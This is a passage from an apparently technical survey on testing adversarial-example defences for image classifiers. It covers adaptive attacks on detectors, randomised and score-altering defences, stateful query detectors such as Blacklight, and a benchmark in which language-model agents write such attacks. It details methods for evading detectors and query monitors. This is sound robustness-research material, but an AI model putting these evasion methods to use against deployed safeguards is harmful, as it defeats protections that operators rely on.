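J(x) + λ ℓ_CNN(x), with x within ε of the original image

where J is the margin loss, ℓ_CNN is minus the logarithm of the probability that PixelCNN gives the image, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. At the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the new examples. PixelCNN even gave them higher probabilities than the clean images they came from.

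Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and adaptive attacks could evade all ten. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not in fact intrinsic. The PixelCNN result fits this conclusion, because the low probabilities came from an attack that was not designed to keep them high.

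The joint loss worked against PixelCNN, but a sum of two losses can also point the attacker to the wrong image. Suppose the attack succeeds when the margin J and the detector's suspicion score g are both below zero, and that it can reach three images within the budget:

| Image | J | g | J + 0.5g | J + g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −6 | −2 | −5 | accepted, but labelled correctly |
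| B | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | accepted and labelled wrongly |
| C | −4 | 2 | −3 | −2 | labelled wrongly, but flagged |

Only B is a success, but no value of λ makes it the best of the three. With λ = 0.5 the attack selects C, and with λ = 1 it selects A. The tester would record a failed attack even though a successful image was available.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The attack uses up image A's budget making it look far more harmless than it needs to. They add that λ has to suit the whole search, but a value that works near the end may be wrong at the start. The gradients for the two goals can also point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one undoes progress on the other.

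Their selective attack never adds the losses. At each step it lowers J if the classifier is still right, and otherwise lowers g. This stops it from pursuing a goal it has already reached, but it can still swing back and forth between opposed gradients. Their orthogonal attack deals with that by removing from one gradient the part that lies along the other. While the classifier is still right, it follows

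∇J − [ (∇J · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g) ] ∇g

and once the classifier is wrong, J and g change places.

Suppose that, for two pixels, ∇J is (3, 1) and ∇g is (−1, 1). A step against ∇J alone would lower the margin but raise the suspicion score. Since ∇J · ∇g is −2 and ∇g · ∇g is 2, the formula gives (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). A small step against (2, 2) still lowers the margin but leaves the suspicion score unchanged, because the changes from the two pixels cancel. A joint loss with λ = 1 would give the same result at this step, but the next step may need a different λ, which the formula recalculates every time.

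Bryniarski and colleagues attacked three published detectors besides the trapdoor defence. Dense Layer Analysis checks for unusual activity inside the network. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that is given a transformed image. The third uses statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The table gives the share of attacked images that were classified with a randomly chosen wrong label and passed the detector, when the detector's false positive rate was 5%.

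| Detector | Original tests, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 99% | 100% |

The orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget, so a tester should run both. The steganalysis result should be read with some caution because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replacing its original final stage with a small neural network. They defeated the approach of detecting attacks from those statistics, but the published system might have been harder to attack.

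Defenders can respond by training the detector on such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector, using PGD to find images that raise the detector's loss and then training it to lower that loss. The detector's robustness depends on the quality of the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that were trained on attacks too weak for them and ended up less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

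### What a robust detector would imply

Before building any attack, a tester can use Tramèr's construction to assess whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The construction turns a detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at ε/2.

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 100, the budget ε is 8, and an attacker moves the pixel to 104, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches within ε/2 = 4 of that value, from 100 to 108, for a value that the detector accepts. Every value in that range is within 8 of the clean one, so a robust detector either rejects it or labels it correctly. The detector must also accept the clean value and label it correctly, so the search always finds an accepted value, and its label is correct.

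The proof applies this argument in reverse, starting from a classifier error. If the classifier mislabels an attacked image within ε/2 of a clean one, there are three possible causes. The detector may have accepted the attacked image with a wrong label. It may have accepted, with a wrong label, an image found in the search, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. Or it may have rejected every image in the search range, including the clean one. In each case the detector fails on that clean image, so the classifier can't fail on more images than the detector does.

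Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. For example, if a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits in each group of three but can correct only one.

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. CPR, the defence that rejects an input when PGD finds a nearby image with a different label, uses much the same idea. But the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

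Neither construction is practical, because nobody can exhaustively search thousands of dimensions for every image. Running PGD instead gives no guarantee, because it could miss the one accepted image that the proof relies on.

Tramèr argues that such a robust classifier would be surprising even though it is slow, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the main limit seems to be a lack of data. The constructed classifier uses no more data than the detector did, and its extra computation comes only after training. This argument is reasonable, though Tramèr accepts that it isn't a proof.

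Defences with mathematical proofs of robustness offer some support for the theory, which predicts that a classifier's robust accuracy will match that of a detector with twice the perturbation budget. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%.

Most papers proposing detectors without proofs claim far more robustness. One claims at least 75% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. A detector can also pass this check and still not work. The Odds are Odd, a 2019 paper, claimed at least 66% for its detector at 8/255. This was plausible because the best classifier had 79% at 4/255, but an adaptive attack later reduced the detection rate to zero.

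### Attacks on randomised defences

If a defence makes random choices, an image that fools it once may not fool it again. The attacker wants an image that works for most choices and so minimises the average margin

E_r [ J_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ J_rᵢ(x)

where r stands for the defence's random choices and r₁ to r_n are separate draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which is why averaging gradients over many draws works against such defences. The technique is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Even one fresh draw per step can be enough, as it was against random resizing and padding, because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

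The averaging has to happen inside the attack. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends each image with others before classifying it. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples. Each run had followed an unreliable gradient, and averaging the results of failed attacks seldom produces a successful one. The defence kept about 57% accuracy under this test and 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. The small difference suggested that the test was too weak, since an attack built for a defence should do much better than one that ignores it.

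Tramèr and colleagues put Mixup Inference's blending inside the attack, so that every gradient step averaged over several blends. With 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without Mixup Inference had 42.5% accuracy, so nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared.

ME-Net shows how much the number of draws matters. It deletes a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The designers attacked it with BPDA from several starting points, treating this step as the identity. Restarts don't make up for noisy gradients within each run. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 random masks per step instead:

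| Attack on ME-Net (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, average of 40 masks | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used during training was too weak. However, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained network without its random step, they could not get accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images seems to have made the network slightly more robust.

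ME-Net's original evaluation also used SPSA and the Boundary Attack, which Tramèr and colleagues say perform poorly against randomised defences. They suggest that averaging might make score-based attacks more effective.

Randomness in a defence can cause errors even without an attack. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted clean test images to a defence based on generative classifiers, it mislabelled them between 5% and 10% of the time. If each submission has an independent 5% chance of an error, an attacker who submits the same clean image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The defender can reduce this risk by averaging over more random samples for each classification, but this makes every classification slower. The tester should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets and measure how often clean images are mislabelled at least once in the same number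 of attempts.

### Two defences that had passed their own tests

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to destroy the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With the setting that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the scores jump about, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the scores even a short distance away.

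The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no repeats. For a gradient-free attack, they relied on transfer from an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest attack of its kind. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal features. The best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time at such budgets, so a transfer test could hardly have refuted a claim of 50%.

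The missing test sends images to the defended network itself and measures slopes over a wider distance. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without reliably improving. They then estimated an average slope from 20,000 random points around the image, with a typical distance of 8/255 per pixel, and took 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. They call this a black-box attack, but the formula printed in the paper averages gradients at the random points. Score differences like those SPSA uses would serve the same purpose.

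This attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, slightly more than the largest SPSA runs of Uesato and colleagues. The defence's designers could probably have found the same weakness with an SPSA run of that size. A small run might have missed it, because the jumps in the score would have made a gradient estimate from a few dozen directions unreliable.

The Odds are Odd failed for a different reason. It adds random noise to the image many times and checks how far the predicted class's lead over each other class falls on average. If the lead over any class falls by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The designers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean images. Invented leads show how several kinds of image would fare with a threshold of 1:

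| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | no |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | yes |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 | yes |
| PGD with averaging over noise | 20 | 17 | 3 | yes |
| Copying the logits of a clean image | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | no |

The designers tested the middle three kinds of attack. Their tests adapted to the defence's randomness by averaging over the noise, but PGD's objective was still to make the wrong class's lead as large as possible. An unusually large lead has further to fall, so the detector could easily recognise the attack.

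Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise the distance between the two sets of logits:

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

The attacked image then has the same confidence as an ordinary image of the wrong class. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images when it used one source of noise. With ten sources it caught 10%, because each check had to be looser to keep the overall false positive rate the same. When the attack also averaged the logits over the noise, detection fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector flags clean images. The same method might not work against an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match.

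Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't show what share of all defences would fail. The attacks also didn't reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. But designers from twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the findings, so errors in the new attacks are unlikely.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. According to the paper, adversarial training is still robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on clean images and does not protect against kinds of change not seen in training. The miscalculated gradients that *Auto-ART* describes for diffusion-based defences are a recent version of an old mistake, in which testers used a standard attack without checking that it suited the defence.

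### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they examined, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It could not be applied directly to detectors. Unlike AutoAttack, an AI agent based on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack.

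Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents can break defences when given their code, in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and could run those from 46 papers, in 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to read. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the originals.

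General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through the attack in four stages: running the defence on an image, obtaining a gradient, getting FGSM to work, and getting PGD to work. The table shows for how many of the 51 implementations each model completed each stage.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
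|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Obtaining a gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 implementations, or about 21%. Most of its failures came before any attack began. It could not get 20 defences to run in the required form, and could not obtain a gradient for another nine. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

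Some failures involved the attack itself. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up substitute, the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never worked out how to get around them. Giving it a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

Tidy code made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching exercises, but only six or nine of the 51 real implementations (the paper gives both counts). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on real code but broke only 13 of the exercises, so a test made only of exercises would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for real use.

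A perfect score on this benchmark may be impossible, because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than half of its clean accuracy under their strongest PGD attack and so would not count as broken. Carlini and colleagues also warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

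The results date from March 2025, and much newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the counts are little evidence of what agents can do now. They probably understate what even those models could have achieved, because the agent followed a fixed sequence of gradient-based steps. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks can break many defences. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, needs only a running defence, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of them running.

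## Can a defence mislead score-based attacks too?

SPSA and Square Attack do not need gradients, but they still depend on the scores the defended system returns. A defender can make those scores uninformative without changing any labels.

A defence can mislead a score-based attack just by rounding the scores it returns. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.973 for cat. SPSA queries two slightly altered copies with δ = 0.01, and the classifier gives them 0.9735 and 0.9725. The difference is 0.001, so the estimated slope is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, both copies return 0.97 and the estimated slope is zero. The label still comes from the unrounded scores, so the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier.

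As with rounded pixels, a wider probe recovers the slope. If the slope stays the same out to δ = 0.1, the unrounded scores are 0.978 and 0.968. The service rounds them to 0.98 and 0.97, so the estimate is again 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Other defences add noise, return scores that lead the attack in the wrong direction, or refuse queries that resemble earlier ones. Each needs a different response.

### Random noise

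Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to every image before classifying it. An attacker who compares the scores of x and x + δu is then really comparing two noisy images. If the score has a constant slope g, the difference is

δ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

where u is the attacker's random direction and v₁ and v₂ are the defender's noise. The attacker wants the first term. The second is typically √2 ν/δ times as large, which for ν = 0.02 and δ = 0.001 is about 28 times.

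One answer is to send each image several times and average the scores. Averaging n repeats divides the error by √n, so it would take about 800 repeats to make the two terms equal. Raising δ to 0.028 has the same effect without extra queries.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) claimed that even a little noise neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues reply that earlier work overestimated how well small noise works because it did not consider attackers who widen their probes. When the noise size ν and the probe size δ were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. But a probe can also be too wide. On ImageNet, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

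Qin and colleagues also tested averaging. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack failed within 10,000 queries, with ν = 0.02 and a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Each image sent once | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% |

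Averaging helped Square Attack a great deal. With ten repeats and a limit of 100,000 queries, its failure rate fell to 34.2%, though successful attacks took 5,763 queries on average instead of 1,448. NES gained little because its δ was only 0.001, so ten repeats still left far more noise than signal. ECO did worse with averaging, probably because the repeats used up queries it needed to measure other blocks.

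Qin and colleagues then tuned the probe and the number of repeats for each attack, on a larger network. NES failed on 5% of images, Square Attack on 11.6% and ECO on 68.8%. Without the noise, each attack failed on at most 2%. A tester who ran only ECO would have concluded that the noise protects about two-thirds of images, even though NES could fool the same system on 95%.

The noise also lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. When it was added to an adversarially trained network, Square Attack failed on 73.0% of images instead of 49.9%. That gain may come partly from the noise disrupting the attack's search. A tester who owns the model can check this by attacking it with the noise off, then submitting the resulting images with the noise on.

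Qin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that the defence's noise reverses a comparison in a search such as Square Attack. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that a defender needs a lower limit, because noise that hardly ever misleads the attacker would also satisfy an upper one.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the network's hidden layers instead, and argue that this also hinders attacks that use only labels. Averaging over repeated queries is again the obvious test if the noise is fresh for every query. If the defender derives the noise from the image itself, the same image always gets the same score, so the attacker has to average over slightly different copies of the image.

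### Scores that point the wrong way

A defender can also leave the image and the network alone and rewrite the scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence of this kind, known as AAA. It divides the margin into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one. If L is the true margin, the linear version aims to report

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

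where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With their setting of τ = 6, some true and reported margins are:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |

Suppose an attack has reached a true margin of 5. A change that lowers the true margin to 4 is progress, but the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards the change. A change that raises the true margin to 5.5 lowers the reported margin to 0.5, so the attacker keeps it. The attacker can get past this only with a single change large enough to move the true margin into the next interval or across the decision boundary.

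On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Chen, Huang and colleagues report these accuracies under Square Attack:

| Defence | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| AAA, linear | 81.36% | 80.59% |

AAA adds almost no computing time and leaves clean accuracy at about 95%. It also brings the network's confidence closer to its accuracy, which is useful to ordinary users. But a tester should notice that the search had practically stopped, since 2,400 further queries lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

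AAA is designed to leave the labels unchanged, so an image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. Square Attack fooled the undefended network on all but 0.09% of the test images, so the defended system's robust accuracy can hardly be higher than 0.09%. A tester can show this by running the attack on the scores before the defence alters them. Chen, Huang and colleagues state that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness.

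The paper claims that the defence can withstand attackers who know about it. In a test with 100 queries, an attacker who always moved opposite to the direction the scores indicated reduced the linear version's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. The paper therefore proposes a second version, in which the reported margin rises and falls along a sine curve as the true margin falls. This version kept 76.41% accuracy under the same attack.

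An attacker can alternate too. *Dashed Line Defense* lowers the reported margin until progress stalls, then raises it until progress stalls again, and so on. The paper tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. It also proposed its own defence, DLD, and tested that with simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts a change that seems to make things worse. These are the accuracies for one of its three networks:

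| Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Square Attack with reversals | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Square Attack with annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The reversals removed most of AAA's protection within the same query limit. DLD's much better result is almost no evidence of its robustness, because the attack was so weak. The paper describes 66.3% as DLD's accuracy under the worst-case adaptive attack, but that annealing attack left 61.5% accuracy on a network with no defence.

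DLD uses two formulas and switches between them across narrow intervals of the true margin. With the paper's settings, it reports a true margin L between 0 and 6 as either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L, so a true margin of 4 becomes 4.6 or 0.6. The paper proves that an attacker who keeps only changes that appear to help has very little chance of success, even with unlimited queries. For a randomised version of DLD, that chance is at most 0.05% if the true margin starts at 6 or more and no single change moves it by more than 0.5.

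The proof does not cover an attacker who undoes the formulas. In this interval, the first formula gives only values above 1.8 and the second only values below it, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which one produced a score, although the paper argues otherwise. A reported 4.6 gives a true margin of (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4, and a reported 0.6 gives (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. The attacker can therefore recover the true margin, apart from rounding errors, and run Square Attack as if the defence were absent. None of the four attacks in the paper's main comparison does this.

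Defences against score-based attacks are still appearing, including *Random Logit Scaling* in July 2026 and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* in October. If such a defence leaves the labels unchanged, the first test to run is an attack on the unaltered scores.

### Attacks that use only labels

A tester who cannot get at the unaltered scores can ignore scores altogether. The Boundary Attack works this way, and HopSkipJumpAttack is a faster method that estimates a direction from labels. It first finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the line between a misclassified image and the original. It then queries n random points around the boundary and computes

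(1/n) Σ [ φ(x + ζuᵢ) − φ̄ ] uᵢ

where φ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for a right one, φ̄ is the average of those values, and ζ is a small distance. Suppose that, for two pixels, the points in directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) get a wrong label and those in directions (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) get the right one. The average is (1, 0), so raising the first pixel leads further into the region of wrong labels. The attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

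Each query gives only a yes-or-no answer, so such attacks need many queries, often up to tens of thousands of similar ones according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Chen, Huang and colleagues ran one, RamBoAttack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The table compares RamBoAttack with Square Attack, each with 2,500 queries and an l2 budget.

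| l2 budget | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA | RamBoAttack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 92.63% | 94.78% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 82.38% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 72.99% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.46% | 10.38% |

Chen, Huang and colleagues use these figures to argue that label-only attacks are a limited threat, which was true at small budgets with 2,500 queries. At a budget of 2.5, though, the comparison counts against the defence. AAA does not change labels, so RamBoAttack, which uses only labels, should do about as well with it as without it, leaving accuracy near 10%. Square Attack, which also uses scores, left accuracy at 63%, so the scores must be misleading it, much as masked gradients mislead gradient-based attacks.

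Label-only attacks work less well against random noise, because noise can flip the label of an image near the decision boundary. The attacker then has to send each image several times and take the majority label.

A transfer attack needs no feedback. Qin and colleagues left such attacks out, arguing that outsiders seldom have the target's training data, and Chen, Huang and colleagues say that AAA cannot prevent them. Neither group measured how often transfer attacks succeed, but a defence that changes only the scores does not change their success rate.

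### Remembering past queries

The attacks described so far, other than transfer, send long runs of nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for such runs. The system stores each user's recent queries and passes every image through a network trained to place similar-looking images close together. If a new query is too close, on average, to its nearest stored neighbours, the system flags it and can cancel the account.

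Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them in random order. Even at that rate, a user who sends 1,000 unrelated images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. They acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) measures the defence by how many accounts an attacker needs, because an attacker can open new ones. Square Attack needed 2 accounts on average, the Boundary Attack 14, NES 18 and HopSkipJumpAttack 21, and each succeeded on at least 98% of images.

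*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removes this loophole by comparing each query with those from all accounts. The system rounds the pixel values coarsely and computes a short code, or hash, for each of many runs of pixels. A small change to the image leaves most runs the same after rounding, so most codes still match. The system rejects a query that shares too many codes with any earlier one. It flagged most attacks, including ECO, after two to six queries, and rejecting the flagged queries reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%.

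Chen, Carlini and Wagner had anticipated one response, which they called query blinding. The attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise alters each query so that it no longer resembles the last. Feng and colleagues found that this seldom works, because changes large enough to avoid detection also make the attacker's measurements unreliable.

Their own method uses the rejections to find the smallest spacing between images that the system accepts, since each refusal shows that two images were too similar. For NES, the attacker might try random changes of size 0.05, then go up to 0.075 if the system rejects too many of them or down to 0.025 if it accepts enough. The attack then runs at the spacing it has found and draws a new query whenever the system refuses one. The adapted Square Attack changes several squares at a time, also to avoid rejections.

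Feng and colleagues tested this against Blacklight on 100 images from each dataset, with up to 100,000 queries per image. The unadapted attacks did not succeed on any of the images.

| Adapted attack | Feedback used | CIFAR-10 success | Mean queries | ImageNet success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
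| HopSkipJumpAttack | labels | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

(NES and HopSkipJumpAttack had to produce a chosen wrong label, which is harder. The query counts include only successful attacks.)

The defender can respond by also rejecting queries that are less similar to earlier ones. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded on more than 63% of CIFAR-10 images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these defences and relates them to the false positive rate.

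A defence could also answer suspicious queries with random labels instead of refusing them, so that the attacker can't learn from refusals. Feng and colleagues object that anyone could then send the same image twice and get a wrong label without changing a pixel.

*Dashed Line Defense* cites two newer detectors of this kind from 2025, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* proposes another. The results of Feng and colleagues do not show that these newer systems fail, but testing them without attackers who adapt their spacing would repeat the mistake made with Blacklight.

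### Higher costs and fewer errors

A paper on any of these defences can report that accuracy under attack rose from nearly zero to 80%. AAA and Blacklight make the underlying network's errors harder to find without removing any of them, so readers may wrongly take the higher accuracy to mean that the classifier makes fewer errors.

For a model that people can reach only through a hosted service, the extra queries an attacker needs can matter. After 100 queries of Square Attack, AAA's sine version kept 78% accuracy where the undefended network kept 39%, and attackers who reversed their search gained only two more points. That is a worthwhile gain for a defence that adds almost no computation, if the service really can hold an attacker to 100 queries per image. The gain is provisional because nobody seems to have published results for the alternating attack at so low a limit.

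The added cost to the attacker may still be small. NES needed about 900 queries to attack a CIFAR-10 image on an undefended model and 1,540 on a model defended by Blacklight. Feng and colleagues note that commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the defence added less than a dollar per image. The largest increase they found was about $18, for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet.

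A query limit also has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, or the attacker can get around it by registering more. Even then, it does not stop transfer attacks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared offline, and they suggest combining it with a form of adversarial training designed to resist such attacks.

The two claims therefore need different tests. To check how much harder the defence makes an attack, the tester should keep the defence running, enforce the service's real query limit, and use the strongest attack adapted to the defence. To look for remaining errors, the tester should remove the limit, turn off the noise, the altered scores or the query memory, and attack the network alone by every available means. The tester should then submit the resulting images to the complete system.

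## What should a report contain for its robustness claim to be believed?

A report should first state whether it tests the claim that few errors exist within the perturbation budget or the claim that a certain kind of attacker will struggle to find them. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim. "Our classifier resists adversarial examples" is too vague to refute. A better claim, which one good attack could disprove, would be that an attacker who knows the whole system and may change each pixel by up to 8/255 can get a wrong label accepted on at most 40% of CIFAR-10 test images.

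### The order of the tests

1. State the attacker's access and the budget, and measure accuracy and false positives on clean images.
2. Run a strong white-box attack on the complete system, including any preprocessing and any detector.
3. Run at least one score-based attack, and a label-only attack as well if the defence might distort the scores.
4. Run transfer attacks from several source models, tuned on the target.
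5. Design an adaptive attack, using what the earlier results reveal about the defence.
6. Count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it.

The adaptive attack comes late because the score-based and transfer results can show where the white-box attack is going wrong.

No fixed number of steps is sure to be enough for the white-box attack, so the tester should double the steps and check that the success rate stays the same. In 2018, Carlini recommended 1,000 steps and at least ten random starting points, on a page he has since marked as out of date. The joint paper that replaced it says attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1, but it also cites a case that needed a million.

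The tester should also run attacks that target specific wrong labels. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, usually lowers the score of the right class, while a targeted one raises the score of a chosen wrong class, and the two can produce different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the same attack left 48.4% accuracy when untargeted and 35.9% when it targeted nine wrong labels in turn.

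For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with a source model as similar to the defended model as possible, such as the same network without the defence's extra layers. This is a reasonable place to start, but the case of the guided denoiser shows that testing with this source alone is not enough.

Running several versions of one attack adds little evidence of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) combines the results of four attacks image by image, but three of them (FGSM, PGD with 20 steps and PGD with 100 steps) are versions of the same attack. Its separate AutoAttack results are therefore more informative.

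The combined accuracy over N images is

(1/N) Σ over x of min over attacks a of 1[ f(a(x)) = y ]

where 1[…] is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum has to come inside the sum, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

An evaluation should also list every attack's settings and include the code and the exact trained model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Comparisons with older defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured. For example, a defence that claimed 99% but fell to 80% under a later attack should be compared at 80%.

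### AutoAttack's four parts

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. AutoAttack needs no tuning and runs four attacks in turn, each on the images still classified correctly after the previous ones.

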